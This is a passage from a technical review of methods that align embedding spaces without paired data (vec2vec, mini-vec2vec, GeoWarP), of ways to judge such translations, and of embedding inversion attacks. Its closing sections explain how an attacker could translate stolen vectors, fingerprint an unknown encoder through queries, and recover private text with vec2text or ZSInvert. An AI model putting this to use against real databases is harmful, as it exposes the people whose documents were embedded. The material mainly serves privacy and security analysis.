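where c measures how much the two versions of a text differ and λ is how strongly the training spreads texts out. Setting the derivative to zero gives G = (λ/2c) · I, so the best encoder stretches small differences equally in all directions. Two encoders trained this way differ locally only by a scale factor, √(λ₁/λ₂). The argument assumes that the two versions of a text differ equally in every direction, which is a strong idealisation, and it says nothing about distant texts. Chen and colleagues also found weaker agreement for encoders without contrastive training.

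These results seem to conflict with mini-vec2vec, which starts by comparing the similarities of distant cluster centres. Averaging probably explains the discrepancy. Two encoders may differ on the distance between a passage on tides and one on tennis, but such differences partly cancel when each centre is the average of more than a thousand passages. The refinement steps then rely on near neighbours, on which the encoders do agree.

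Finding a rotation without pairs can also be harder than these five encoders suggest. Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and Liu (2026), in *Unsupervised Latent Space Alignment with Hyperspherical Geodesic Matching*, search for it directly. Their program starts from a random orthogonal matrix R and adjusts it to maximise the average of

exp(−θᵢⱼ² / 2σ²)

over all pairs of points, where θᵢⱼ is the angle between the rotated point i and the target point j. Each point contributes most when it lands in a dense part of the other cloud. The search often ends in a false alignment, so they ran it 50 times per dataset and kept the highest score, which took about an hour.

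They tested the rotations by stitching together pairs of image classifiers with the same architecture that had been trained separately. The joined networks classified 96.6% of handwritten digits correctly, compared with 96.8% for a rotation fitted to 1,024 known pairs. The figures were 72.8% and 73.5% on CIFAR-10, and 31.2% and 34.5% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The test is lenient because a rotation can pass it by matching only the class clusters. For word vectors and CLIP, the method often still needed known pairs.

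### Two samples from one source

In the main vec2vec and mini-vec2vec experiments, the two sets of training vectors came from different passages in the same dataset, with the same mix of subjects, style and length. Tweets and medical records were used only to test translators that had been trained on Natural Questions for both sides.

An attacker, by contrast, would have only the stolen vectors from the unknown encoder. The translator would have to learn from those and from a sample of texts that the attacker guesses to be similar. An attacker who knows only the language of the texts is unlikely to find a sample that matches them as closely as the one in the experiments.

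A poor guess could make the translation much worse. Suppose invoices make up 30% of the stolen documents but 1% of the attacker's sample. A translator that puts all the invoices in the right place produces far too many vectors there, which the discriminators can detect, so the adversarial loss rewards moving most of the invoices elsewhere. Mini-vec2vec would have a related problem at the clustering step. Perhaps six of the 20 clusters in the stolen set would be kinds of invoice with no counterparts in the attacker's sample, and step 3 would still have to match them to something.

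In word translation, English–Spanish accuracy fell almost to zero when Søgaard and colleagues trained the two sets of vectors on different kinds of text. Chen and colleagues raise the same concern about databases of text embeddings that overlap only partly. The documents found in only one database have their own structure rather than being random outliers, so a map that fits them better may fit the shared documents worse.

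Their own method therefore avoids a single map and uses 15 to 30 known pairs as anchors. It describes each vector by its distances to a few anchors, scaled so that only the proportions matter, and looks for the most similar description in the other database. It repeats this with many random subsets of the anchors, then adds the matches that recur most often to the anchors for the next round. With 15 pairs, it found more than 90% of the shared items in one dataset for the Mistral and OpenAI encoders. Cannistraci and colleagues had expanded 15 pairs to 300 in a similar way, but every item in their word and image tests had a counterpart.

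### Converters trained on pairs

Unlike an attacker, a company that changes encoders owns the texts and can run both models, so it can easily make pairs. But embedding a billion documents again is expensive. In *Embedding-Converter*, Yoon and Arık (2025) train a network to approximate the new vectors from the old ones.

The converter is an ordinary four-layer network, trained with three losses on texts embedded by both models. The first loss is the difference between the converted vector and the target encoder's vector for the same text. The second penalises changes in the distances between random pairs of texts, and the third does the same for each text and its 100 nearest neighbours. The last two resemble vec2vec's distance loss, but they compare distances between converted vectors with distances between the target encoder's vectors. vec2vec cannot do this because it has no target vectors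 for the same texts.

Yoon and Arık used nDCG@10 to measure how well search works with the converted vectors. This score runs from 0 to 1 and rises as relevant documents appear higher in the first ten results. In the table, searches of the converted documents use queries embedded by the new encoder, Google's Gecko 004. The last column gives the share of the improvement from the old encoder to the new one that conversion achieved.

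| Old encoder | Test collections | Old | Converted | New | Share of improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gecko 003 | 13, partly used in training | 0.507 | 0.536 | 0.561 | 54% |
| Gecko 003 | 12 new ones | 0.427 | 0.454 | 0.481 | 50% |
| OpenAI small | 13, partly used in training | 0.521 | 0.531 | 0.561 | 26% |
| OpenAI small | 12 new ones | 0.425 | 0.441 | 0.481 | 28% |

Conversion between two versions of Google's model achieved about half of the improvement, and conversion from OpenAI's model about a quarter. On some collections, the converted vectors scored lower than the old model's. On HotpotQA, a set of questions, Gecko 003 scored 0.625, Gecko 004 scored 0.689, and the converted vectors scored 0.592. Yoon and Arık accept that a company still has to re-embed its documents to get the full benefit of a new model, and suggest using the converter to estimate whether that is worthwhile.

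They estimate that embedding a billion documents with Gecko 004 would cost $20,480 and take 2,222 hours, compared with $75 and 15 hours for conversion. The abstract's claim of a hundredfold saving holds for time with all three target models they priced. The cost saving varies more, from 22-fold for OpenAI's small model to 273-fold for Gecko 004.

Removing both distance losses lowered the converter's search score from 0.537 to 0.522, while removing vec2vec's single distance loss lowered its accuracy from 0.91 to zero. The converter trains on pairs, so each training text already has a known target embedding and the distance losses only refine the result. Because vec2vec has no pairs, its distance loss supplies most of the information about where each text's embedding should go.

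The gap that remains after training on pairs also limits unpaired translation. A translated vector is a function of the old vector, so it can't contain information that the old encoder discarded. If that encoder gave "the court found him guilty" and "the court found him not guilty" the same vector, every translator, trained with or without pairs, would map both sentences to the same point, even if the new encoder kept them far apart.

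## Aligning images with captions without paired examples

Unlike the encoders in the previous experiments, which all took text as input, an image encoder and a language model have no input in common, and their embedding spaces match only roughly. Earlier work, such as *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?* (Li, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, 2024), connected such models with linear or orthogonal maps fitted to known pairs. A map fitted without pairs can still recover the broad subject of a picture, but can rarely identify which caption belongs to it.

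### Matching averages of whole classes

Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, began with a small version of the problem. For each class of object, such as cats or aeroplanes, they averaged the embeddings of its photographs and, separately, the embeddings of texts describing it. They then looked for the one-to-one matching for which the similarities among the image averages best agree with those among the text averages. This is Gromov-Wasserstein matching.

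Even so, a leading commercial optimiser failed on problems with fewer than 30 classes. The researchers' own solver searches for matchings with a low objective value and also computes a lower bound on the value any matching can have. If a matching reaches that bound, it is optimal.

Across 33 vision models, 27 language models and four datasets, many of the problems had solutions that were more accurate than chance. But accuracy depended heavily on which classes were included. The researchers developed a way to pick sets of classes that were likely to match well, so successes on those sets are weak evidence that an arbitrary set would match.

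They also checked that the agreement between the two spaces falls steadily as more of the correct pairs are shuffled, and this held even for networks with random weights. Some of the agreement must therefore come from the photographs and texts themselves rather than from anything the models learned. The method is also limited because someone has to sort the photographs by class before averaging them.

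### Borrowing CLIP's link between text and images

Jha and colleagues used vec2vec to translate encyclopedia passages between the text embeddings of CLIP, which was trained on images and captions together, and those of five ordinary text encoders. Top-1 accuracy among 8,192 candidates ranged from 0.00 to 0.72, and in four of the ten directions it was 0.01 or less. The test used only text, so it measures how well vec2vec works with a text encoder whose training included images.

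In the one vec2vec test that used images, the researchers embedded 5,000 captions with Granite, a text encoder, translated the vectors into CLIP's space and searched CLIP's embeddings of the 5,000 matching photographs. The right photograph was among the first 16 results for 23% of captions, compared with 75% when CLIP embedded the captions itself and 0.3% for guessing. The result is useful, but CLIP had already learned from paired data how text corresponds to images, so vec2vec only had to translate between two text encoders.

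When Schnaus and colleagues later trained vec2vec directly on image and caption embeddings, its matches were generally close to random. The use of images may not be the only reason, since even between unrelated text encoders, only 3 of 15 vec2vec runs reached 80% accuracy within a fixed training time.

### From clusters to individual pictures

GeoWarP, the method that Schnaus and colleagues introduced in 2026, works on individual images and captions and needs no class labels. It begins like mini-vec2vec, by repeatedly clustering both sets and matching the cluster centres, but it uses 30 clusters on each side and a stronger solver, which looks for the matching with the highest CKA. Thirty rounds, each on a new random sample of 10,000 images and 10,000 captions, give 900 matched pairs of centres. The rest of the method has two steps:

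1. Score images against captions using all 900 pairs, match them one to one in blocks of 10,000, and fit an orthogonal map to the result with the Procrustes formula.
2. Draw a new batch of 10,000 from each side, match it one to one under the current map, and refit the map. Do this 100 times.

The score in step 1 for an image x and a caption y is

score(x, y) = average of (x · a)(y · b) over all matched centres a and b

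Suppose there are only two matched pairs of centres, one for beaches and one for kitchens. A photograph has dot products of 0.8 with the beach image centre and 0.1 with the kitchen image centre. If a caption's dot products with the corresponding caption centres are 0.7 and 0.2, its score is (0.56 + 0.02)/2 = 0.29. A caption with dot products of 0.2 and 0.7 gets a score of about 0.12, so the first caption is the better match.

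The images and captions come from different halves of the dataset, so the program has only approximate pairs to fit, as in mini-vec2vec. An example is a photograph of one beach and a caption about another.

The table compares the FOSCTTM of several starting points (chance is 0.5), using the image encoder DINOv2 and the language model Qwen3-8B on MS COCO, a large collection of captioned photographs.

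| Method | FOSCTTM |
|---|---|
| Sorted similarity profiles, as used for word vectors | 0.472 |
| Gromov-Wasserstein on 1,024 individual items, better of two starts | 0.316 |
| Cluster matching with mini-vec2vec's solver | 0.092 |
| Cluster matching with GeoWarP's solver | 0.076 |
| The same, after the 100 rounds of refitting | 0.020 |

The similarity profiles that gave Artetxe and colleagues a usable starting point for English and Finnish are almost useless here, presumably because they rely on much closer agreement between the spaces. In a separate benchmark, GeoWarP's solver found provably optimal matchings for problems of up to 40 classes. So with 30 clusters, a wrong matching of centres probably reflects a real difference between the two spaces rather than a failed search.

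### How close the translations come

This model pair is a favourable case. Over all 21 combinations of seven vision models and three language models on MS COCO, GeoWarP's average FOSCTTM was 0.154, compared with 0.223 for mini-vec2vec, and GeoWarP did better on 17 of the 21. A version of CLIP trained on 400 million image-caption pairs scored 0.0006. The test set had 40,504 images, so about 6,200 wrong candidates rank ahead of the right one on average with GeoWarP, and about 24 with CLIP.

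The short captions in MS COCO may make a perfect score impossible, because several photographs could fit the same one. But CLIP was tested on the same captions, so their brevity explains very little of the gap.

Schnaus and colleagues also tried matching images from MS COCO with captions from Stanford Paragraph Captions, which are longer. The average FOSCTTM rose to 0.236, mostly because one of the three language models dropped to chance, while the other two did about as well as before. This partly answers the worry that unpaired methods succeed only when the images and captions come from the same dataset. But both datasets still consist of people's descriptions of photographs, and the researchers acknowledge that much text on the web doesn't describe anything visible.

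For Qwen3-8B, the language model that failed, the researchers embedded each caption by prompting the model to imagine what the caption would look like and averaging its internal activations over the text it generated. On MS COCO, this raised the CKA with the image embeddings by 0.099 compared with averaging over the caption's own words. On DOCCI, whose captions are about 140 tokens long, it lowered CKA by 0.144. The researchers suggest that generation fills in visual detail missing from a short caption but adds little to a long one. Cutting DOCCI's captions to their first sentence made the method helpful again, which supports this explanation.

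### What "coarse" means

The map can also label pictures. The researchers embedded phrases such as "a photo of a dog" for every class, translated each image into the language model's space and chose the nearest label. They had fitted the map to other images and captions, without labels. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 averaged 47.4%, compared with 10% for guessing. The right label was among the top five for 30.1% of CIFAR-100 images and 26.5% of ImageNet-100 images, compared with 5% for guessing. With the two models used in the 2025 study, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 69.1%, compared with 37.3% for the earlier method, which had been fitted to CIFAR-10 itself.

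Searching for pictures by caption shows the same pattern. The results usually have the right type of scene and broad category of object, but often aren't the exact picture described. A caption about two brown dogs on a sofa might bring up indoor photographs of pets, with the wrong number of dogs or with cats.

An average score can hide a different sort of error, in which whole groups are swapped. Schnaus and colleagues aligned measurements of gene activity in single cells with measurements of which stretches of DNA were accessible. The four cell lines formed clearly separate groups after translation, but the map swapped two of them. The FOSCTTM for this dataset, about 0.21, is not far from that of many image-caption pairs. Someone without true pairs could easily mistake such a result for a good alignment, because the groups are as distinct as in a correct one.

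### Local and global agreement

Three experiments with DINOv2 and two language models help explain why details get lost. In the first, Schnaus and colleagues clustered the images and captions, then compared the two spaces using cluster centres, members of a single cluster, or random items. They used the same number of items each time, so CKA's tendency to rise with fewer items can't explain the differences. The spaces agreed most on the cluster centres and much less on members of one cluster. For instance, the two models might agree that beaches are more like harbours than kitchens, but disagree about which of two beaches is more like a third.

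In the second experiment, the ten directions in which the embeddings vary most accounted for nearly all of the agreement measured by CKA. The remaining several hundred directions probably contain little information that a translation between such spaces could use. In the third, the researchers capped all cosine similarities in one space at 0.6, which erased the differences between very similar items, and the agreement barely changed. Setting negative similarities to zero also had little effect. Most of the agreement therefore comes from moderately similar items.

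This seems to contradict Gröger and colleagues, who found that vision and language models agree on near neighbours but not on overall distances. Part of the explanation may be that agreement on "near" neighbours in a small dataset is fairly coarse. According to Schnaus and colleagues, Koepke and colleagues (2026) found that agreement on a fixed number of neighbours drops substantially when the dataset grows to millions of items, but stays stable if the number of neighbours is always 1% of the dataset. Among 1,000 photographs, the ten nearest to a picture of a beach might include every other beach. Among a million, the ten nearest could all be nearly identical pictures of the same kind of beach, and the models no longer agree on which these are.

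Schnaus and colleagues saw no strong tendency for larger models to agree better, although the Platonic Representation Hypothesis predicts one. They consider their study too small to settle the question.

Another possibility is to change how the encoders are trained. *DuoJEPA* (Gokmen, Klusty and colleagues, 2026) trained encoders for chest X-rays and radiologists' reports, along with a translator between them that learned from known pairs. The translation was close to a single rotation with rescaling. In a control without the translator's training objective, the two spaces were much less closely related by a rotation. The paired data seems to have brought the spaces into this relation during training.

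Gokmen and colleagues also describe a recent theorem by Balestriero and LeCun. Under certain conditions, encoders trained separately on two kinds of data learn the same representation up to a rotation. One can identify that rotation from known pairs, but not from the averages and covariances of unpaired data alone. The problem is again the perfectly round cloud, because the training method pushes vectors towards that shape. It does this in a small extra network placed after the encoder, so the embeddings themselves may be less round. A training method could therefore make two spaces match almost perfectly while making the match harder to find without pairs.

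### Adding a few known pairs

GeoWarP can use known pairs if there are any. The cluster matching treats them as fixed points, so a cluster near a known photograph should be matched to a cluster near its caption. In the Procrustes step, the known pairs together carry as much weight as the 10,000 guessed ones, so with ten known pairs, each counts as much as 1,000 guesses.

Schnaus and colleagues compared GeoWarP with seven methods that rely on known pairs, using the favourable combination of DINOv2 and Qwen3-8B. With up to 20 pairs, GeoWarP's FOSCTTM was 14 to 28 times lower than that of the best rival. It was 5.4 times lower with 50 pairs and 3.2 times lower with 100. An ordinary orthogonal map did nearly as well as GeoWarP with 1,000 pairs. Most rivals needed 100 to 500 pairs to match GeoWarP's result with none. These ratios mainly reflect how poorly the other methods perform with 20 pairs,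 and they don't measure how much the pairs improved GeoWarP.

A test with generated images gives a better idea of that. The researchers translated each caption into DINOv2's space and gave the result to an image generator trained only on images. A second program answered questions about the generated image, such as whether it contained an object mentioned in the caption. The table gives the share of correct answers on MS COCO captions for two text encoders, MPNet and Contriever. Only MPNet's training data included MS COCO captions.

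| Known pairs | GeoWarP, MPNet | GeoWarP, Contriever | Linear map fitted only to the pairs, MPNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.589 | 0.435 | 0.245 |
| 1 | 0.622 | 0.490 | 0.255 |
| 10 | 0.665 | 0.626 | 0.362 |
| 100 | 0.686 | 0.648 | 0.529 |

Real photographs scored 0.870, and a system trained on tens of millions of pairs scored 0.853. The linear map scored 0.245 with no pairs, which is roughly the score of an unrelated picture because the map is then arbitrary. GeoWarP with MPNet, also without pairs, scored a little over halfway between an unrelated picture and a real photograph.

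Ten pairs raised Contriever's score by 0.19 and MPNet's by 0.08. Pairs seem to help most when the alignment found without them is poor. Increasing the number of pairs from 10 to 100 added only about 0.02 for either encoder. The images generated without pairs usually had the right kind of object and scene, and adding pairs mostly refined individual objects and details of the setting. The image generator was trained only on ImageNet, which probably explains some of the remaining gap.

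## Judging a translation when no true pairs are known

Top-1 accuracy and FOSCTTM require true pairs, which an attacker with a stolen database does not have. The attacker can compute several other measures of quality, but each can look excellent even when the translation is wrong.

### Similarity to the nearest candidate

Without a dictionary, Conneau and colleagues had to decide when to stop adversarial training and which settings to keep. As their criterion, they used CSLS to pick a translation for each of the 10,000 most frequent source words, then averaged the cosine similarity between each translated vector and the vector of the chosen word. They halved the learning rate whenever this average fell. They report that the criterion tracked accuracy better than optimal transport distances did.

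In the toy case with cat, dog, car and kitten, the correct quarter turn puts every word on a target vector, so the average cosine is 1. With no rotation, the nearest targets have cosines of 1, 0.8, 0 and 0.96, which average 0.69, so the criterion correctly ranks the quarter turn higher.

However, the criterion measures how close the translated vectors are to some target, which need not be the right one. If "dog" lies halfway between "cat" and "car", the reflection that swaps "cat" and "car" also scores 1. The score also depends on the number of candidates. In 300 dimensions, the nearest of 1,000 evenly spread random vectors has a cosine of about 0.19 to a given vector, and the nearest of 200,000 has about 0.26. The criterion can therefore be used to compare runs on the same two sets of vectors, but a value such as 0.5 has no fixed meaning. It also can't help when every run has failed, as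 all ten adversarial runs did from English to Finnish.

### Similarity to the true vector

Computing the average cosine similarity to the true vectors requires true pairs, and the result can mislead even when they are known, as it did for the matching baseline from Granite to GTE. In the comparison by Jha and colleagues, the same optimal transport baseline had a top-1 accuracy of 0.00 in all 14 directions between encoders with different base networks, but its average cosine was between 0.67 and 0.85. The table gives the average cosine for three methods, with top-1 accuracy in brackets. The mini-vec2vec figures come from Dar.

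| Direction | Optimal transport | vec2vec | mini-vec2vec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite to GTE | 0.85 (0.00) | 0.87 (0.95) | 0.56 (0.98) |
| GTR to E5 | 0.83 (0.00) | 0.83 (0.84) | 0.49 (0.98) |
| Granite to GTR | 0.70 (0.00) | 0.80 (0.99) | 0.57 (0.99) |
| E5 to GTR | 0.70 (0.00) | 0.74 (0.82) | 0.51 (0.96) |

In translation from GTR to E5, a method that found almost none of the correct texts had the same cosine similarity as one that found 84% of them. Mini-vec2vec has the lowest cosine similarities but nearly the highest accuracy, largely because it subtracts the average vector first.

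Much of the baseline's score comes from the average vector. If unrelated texts in the target space have an average cosine of 0.70, a translator that returned the space's average vector for every text would score an average cosine of √0.70, or about 0.84, even though its output would be the same for every text.

Cosine similarity can rate the worse of two translations higher. From E5 to CLIP, the baseline had a higher cosine than vec2vec (0.77 versus 0.64), but its mean rank for the right text was worse (3,772 versus 2,568).

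### Round trips

Another check is the round-trip error, which Jha and colleagues use in training (the cycle-consistency loss) as a substitute for known pairs.

Round-trip error can be lower for a translator that gets words wrong than for one that gets them all right. If a translator swaps "cat" and "dog" and the return translator swaps them back, every word returns to its start and the error is zero. If another translator gets every word right but its return map is off by 10 degrees, the squared error for vectors of length 1 is 2 − 2 cos 10°, or about 0.03.

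The round-trip test is useless for orthogonal maps because it gives zero error whether the map is right or wrong. The return map is the transpose Wᵀ, and WWᵀ is the identity. Leaving the vectors untranslated also gives zero error and preserves every dot product, yet top-1 accuracy without translation was 0.00 in the same 14 directions.

A small round-trip error shows only that the two maps undo each other, but a large one can be a sign that the translator sends many different texts to nearly the same point.

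### The cost of the matching

Methods that match items by comparing the distances within each space also measure how much the two sets of distances still disagree after matching. Choosing the attempt with the least disagreement is sensible when all the attempts use the same data, as Dar did with cluster matchings and Kawakita and colleagues did with colour ratings.

An experiment by Schnaus and colleagues shows the value and the limit of this rule. They replaced mini-vec2vec's solver with a stronger one, kept the number of clusters at 30, and measured the translation before any refinement. FOSCTTM fell from 0.070 to 0.000 for two text encoders. It barely changed, from 0.221 to 0.216, for the single-cell data in which their method swapped two cell lines, probably because a wrong matching fits that data better than the true one.

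The cost is also hard to interpret on its own, because an acceptable value for one problem may be poor for another. In a test that matched image classes to text classes, the lowest possible cost was 0.186 for 10 classes and 0.292 for 40, even after adjusting for problem size.

A search can also find apparent agreement in noise. A table of similarities among 30 clusters has 435 entries, and there are about 3 × 10³² ways to match the clusters in two such tables. If the entries were independent random numbers, a typical matching would give a correlation within about 0.05 of zero, but the best one could reach about 0.5. Real similarities are not independent, so 0.5 is only a guide. Still, the best CKA found by a search cannot be used in place of the CKA of the true matching.

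### Agreement among runs

Translations are less likely to be arbitrary if several runs with different random starts produce the same ones. To check this without true pairs, we can translate the same vectors with two runs and count how often both choose the same target. If each run is right with probability p, and the runs make unrelated mistakes among thousands of candidates, they agree on about p² of the vectors. Agreement on 81% would then imply an accuracy of about 90%.

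The calculation fails if the runs make the same mistakes. On the single-cell data, Schnaus and colleagues reduced the standard deviation of FOSCTTM across runs from 0.268 to 0.034 by raising the number of clustering rounds from one to 30. The average improved only from 0.389 to 0.216, and the median run had two of the four cell lines swapped, so the runs were probably making the same mistake.

Similar scores across runs are also weaker evidence than similar translations. When the same researchers aligned tissue images with CT scans, FOSCTTM was 0.49 with a standard deviation of 0.01. All the runs scored near chance, but each could have produced different wrong matches.

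### Choosing a run of vec2vec

The choice of run matters most for vec2vec, whose published figures come from the best run for each pair of encoders. Schnaus and colleagues reran the method and averaged five runs per pair, arguing that nobody can identify the best run without true pairs. Averaged over ten pairs of text encoders, FOSCTTM was 0.41 (standard deviation 0.16) for vec2vec and 0.0003 (0.0015) for mini-vec2vec, where chance is 0.5. The table gives the mean rank of the right text among 8,192 texts.

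| Direction | vec2vec, published best run | vec2vec, average of five new runs | mini-vec2vec, average of five new runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite to GTR | 1.19 | 3,335 | 1.2 |
| Granite to E5 | 1.11 | 4,186 | 1.0 |
| GTR to E5 | 2.88 | 4,000 | 1.7 |
| GTR to GTE | 2.31 | 4,333 | 20.6 |
| GTE to E5 (both BERT) | 5.19 | 2,345 | 1.1 |
| Stella to GTE (both BERT) | 1.00 | 1,143 | 1.0 |

Vec2vec did best on the three pairs of BERT-based encoders, where the untranslated vectors already match almost perfectly. Even there, the average run did much worse than leaving the vectors untranslated.

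Some runs can succeed even when the average is near chance. If a failed run scores 0.5 and a successful one scores 0, one success in five gives 0.4, close to the 0.407 for Granite to GTR. For the seven pairs with different base networks, the averages are consistent with about two successes in 35 runs. That is low even for vec2vec, which reached 80% accuracy in 3 of 15 runs between unrelated encoders in an earlier test. At that rate, we would expect seven successes in 35.

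Differences in set-up may explain part of the gap. The new runs used 250,000 passages per encoder, while the original ones used a million. The smaller amount of data alone is unlikely to explain it, because vec2vec still reached at least 0.81 accuracy with 50,000 embeddings from one encoder, though it had a million from the other. Settings could matter more, since an untuned translator in the original paper had an accuracy of 0.00. The rerun is good evidence that vec2vec is unreliable, but weaker evidence of how often it fails when carefully tuned.

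The argument that no signal can identify a good run is also too strong, because an attacker could look for two runs that agree. Two successful runs would give mostly the same translations, while failed runs would usually disagree with each other and with the successful ones. If one run in five succeeds, ten runs have a 62% chance of including at least two successes, though they could take from ten days to more than two months on one GPU. Conneau's criterion might also work, but it would need testing on vec2vec, whose training pushes wrong translations to look like genuine vectors.

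Mini-vec2vec also has a selection problem, though a much smaller one. Its mean rank for translation from GTR to GTE was 20.6, with a standard deviation of 36.5 across five runs, which suggests that one run was much worse than the others.

### Predicting success with CKA

Schnaus and colleagues tested whether the similarity of two spaces predicts how well they can be aligned, using 14 pairs of datasets or encoders from seven fields, including astronomy, chemistry and medicine. CKA, a measure of similarity between spaces, explained 69% of the variance in FOSCTTM, the fraction of samples closer than the true match. It explained 73% for image and language models, while a measure of how many nearest neighbours the two spaces share explained 40%.

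| What they aligned | CKA | FOSCTTM |
|---|---|---|
| Gene activity and surface proteins in single cells | 0.96 | 0.22 |
| Gene activity and accessible DNA in blood cells | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Text from two encoders | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| Brain scans of two people | 0.62 | 0.03 |
| Tissue images and gene activity | 0.62 | 0.37 |
| Human and mouse cells | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Galaxy images and spectra | 0.18 | 0.57 |
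| Tissue images and CT scans | 0.05 | 0.49 |

Low CKA was a reliable warning sign, as all six pairs with scores near chance had a CKA of 0.25 or less. High CKA was less informative. The pair with the highest CKA, 0.96, had a FOSCTTM of 0.22, but its results varied greatly between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.13. Two pairs with a CKA of 0.62 had very different results. A few large groups of items can dominate CKA, so it may be high even when individual items are hard to tell apart.

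The search can also fail to find a good map when one exists. In another test, one speech model embedded recordings of two people reading the same sentences. CKA was 0.855, and the untranslated vectors already matched perfectly, but GeoWarP's map had a FOSCTTM of 0.265.

CKA requires matched items, and the researchers used up to 10,000 per comparison. Anyone who has these pairs can also use them to test the map directly. The researchers call finding a predictor that needs only unpaired data an open problem.

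### Confidence in translators trained on pairs

A company converting its old embeddings to a new model has pairs to train the translator on, but it still needs to know when to trust the results on new documents. Yang and Cao's *Generalizable and Composable Multi-Model Embedding Translation* (International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), 2026) addresses three situations in which errors grow: inputs unlike the training data, collections that mix vectors from several models, and chains of translations from one model to a second and then a third.

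Good scores for individual translators don't guarantee that a chain of them is accurate. If two translators each produce vectors with a cosine of 0.8 to the true ones, and their errors are unrelated, applying one after the other gives a vector with a cosine of about 0.64 to the true one.

Yang and Cao derive a bound on the translation error from the geometry of the spaces and use it to build a confidence measure. They combine this measure with a mixture of experts, a network whose specialised parts each adapt to a region of the data. They test the method on 90 ordered pairs of ten embedding models across six datasets. With mixed collections and chains, recall@100 (the share of relevant documents among the first 100 results) falls by 0.5% to 2.6%, compared with 7.2% to 92.3% for existing methods.

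This kind of confidence measure helps identify which inputs a translator can handle when the translator is broadly right, but an attacker also needs to know whether it is broadly right. A translator trained without pairs could swap two subjects and still look reliable on documents about either one, because both would be familiar from training.

### How many held-out pairs expose a failure

A few true pairs are enough to detect a complete failure, and three would have been enough to separate the failed vec2vec runs from the good ones. A map that picks at random among 8,192 texts finds the right one with probability 1/8,192, so its chance of getting even one of three pairs right is about 0.04%. A map with 90% accuracy has a 0.1% chance of missing all three.

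Maps between images and captions need a different test, because even a useful map rarely ranks the right caption first. If a map is no better than chance, the FOSCTTM of each held-out pair is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. GeoWarP averages 0.154 on MS COCO. A chance-level map would average that or lower about 0.2% of the time on five pairs, and about 0.002% of the time on ten. A useful map can do badly on a few captions, so ten or twenty pairs are safer than five.

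Partial failures are harder to catch. If a swap affects half of the items, five random pairs have a 97% chance of including at least one affected item. If it affects only 5%, a 95% chance requires 59 random pairs. Choosing one or two pairs from each cluster is more efficient. With 30 clusters, for example, 30 to 60 pairs would be enough to check every cluster. Even if a translation passes this test, finding out whether the two systems apply a term to the same cases requires testing their behaviour.

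The pairs used to test the map should not also be used to fit it, because in 768 dimensions a rotation has enough freedom to bring ten pairs close together even if it is wrong everywhere else. Someone with 20 pairs could use ten to improve the map and keep ten to test it. The test pairs should also resemble the data of interest, since vec2vec translators that did well on encyclopedia passages often failed on medical records.

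## Recovering private text from translated embeddings

Researchers have built tools that turn embeddings back into text, but each works only in the space of an encoder that the attacker can run. Accurately translating vectors from an unknown encoder into such a space lets an attacker use these tools on them. This matters to any organisation that deletes its documents and keeps only their embeddings, believing the embeddings to be anonymous summaries.

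### What a vector retains

An embedding has plenty of room for the text it represents. A vector of 768 32-bit numbers holds 24,576 bits, while a passage of 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 needs only about 480. Search encoders also benefit from using some of this room for detail, because a query that names a patient should find that patient's record.

Recovering the text, or facts about it, is called inversion. An attacker who can run the encoder can check any guess by embedding it and comparing the result with the stolen vector. Trying every possible passage of 32 tokens is hopeless, since there are about 10¹⁴⁴ of them. Vec2text, which Morris and colleagues published in 2023, uses two language models to make better guesses:

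1. The attacker embeds millions of public passages, which gives as many pairs of text and vector for training.
2. The first model learns to write a rough guess at the text from its vector.
3. The attacker embeds the guess. The second model receives the stolen vector, the guess's vector, the difference between the two and the guess itself, and writes a corrected version.
4. Step 3 repeats until the guess stops getting closer.

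Elaasar and Lopes (2026) report in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* that vec2text, in its strongest setting, recovered 92% of 32-token texts word for word. They trained the same attack on two commercial encoders, from OpenAI and Mistral, and on GTR, an older open encoder. The table gives the percentage of texts of 60 to 80 characters that the attack recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces. Each figure comes from 800 texts.

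| Type of text | GTR | Mistral | OpenAI small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions about health | 14.8 | 31.6 | 47.4 |
| General instructions | 11.1 | 18.5 | 24.5 |
| The same instructions, paraphrased | 8.1 | 12.6 | 19.8 |
| Wikipedia passages | 9.0 | 9.9 | 14.4 |
| Short pieces of code | 6.0 | 7.0 | 9.8 |

The health texts were questions and requests that contained words such as "symptom", not patient records. Many follow a pattern ("What are the symptoms of ..."), which may explain why they were the easiest to recover. Elaasar and Lopes did not test how well the attack guesses without a vector, so some of its success may come from the language model's ability to predict what people usually write. That can't account for many of the exact matches, because a model would rarely guess 70 characters correctly by chance. A determined attacker might recover more, since this attack made at most five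 corrections and pursued only one guess at a time.

### What the attacker needs

Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte (2026), in *Embedding Inference Attack*, compared the requirements of six inversion attacks. Each needs either query access to the encoder or leaked pairs of texts and their vectors.

An attacker can usually get query access to a commercial encoder easily, because the company sells it. With that access, the attacker doesn't need to train an inverter. ZSInvert, a 2025 method, uses a general language model to propose texts, keeps those whose embeddings are closest to the stolen vector, and uses the model to generate variations on them.

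Leaked pairs can replace query access, but they give much poorer results. TEIA, a 2024 attack, uses a small set of pairs to train a substitute for the encoder. Raelijohn and colleagues quote its ROUGE-L scores on two datasets as 0.22 and 0.13. ROUGE-L measures, from 0 to 1, how much of the original wording survives in the right order, so at these scores the attack recovers only scattered words and phrases.

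An attacker who has only the vectors may not know which encoder produced them, but may be able to find out if the vectors belong to a working search system. Raelijohn and colleagues assume that the system searches public documents and that its encoder is on a list of known candidates. The attacker sends a query to the system, runs the same query through each candidate, and rules out any candidate that returns different documents, even if only one differs. Strings of random letters can be useful queries because they land in parts of the space where encoders are less likely to agree.

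Attackers therefore don't need unpaired translation for many stolen databases. It matters when the owner trained a private encoder, or when outsiders cannot query the encoder or obtain pairs from it. Before vec2vec, the vectors in such cases seemed fairly safe.

### Reading vectors from an unknown encoder

Jha and colleagues tested what an attacker could learn from vectors that vec2vec had translated. They used the translators trained on encyclopedia passages, without further training.

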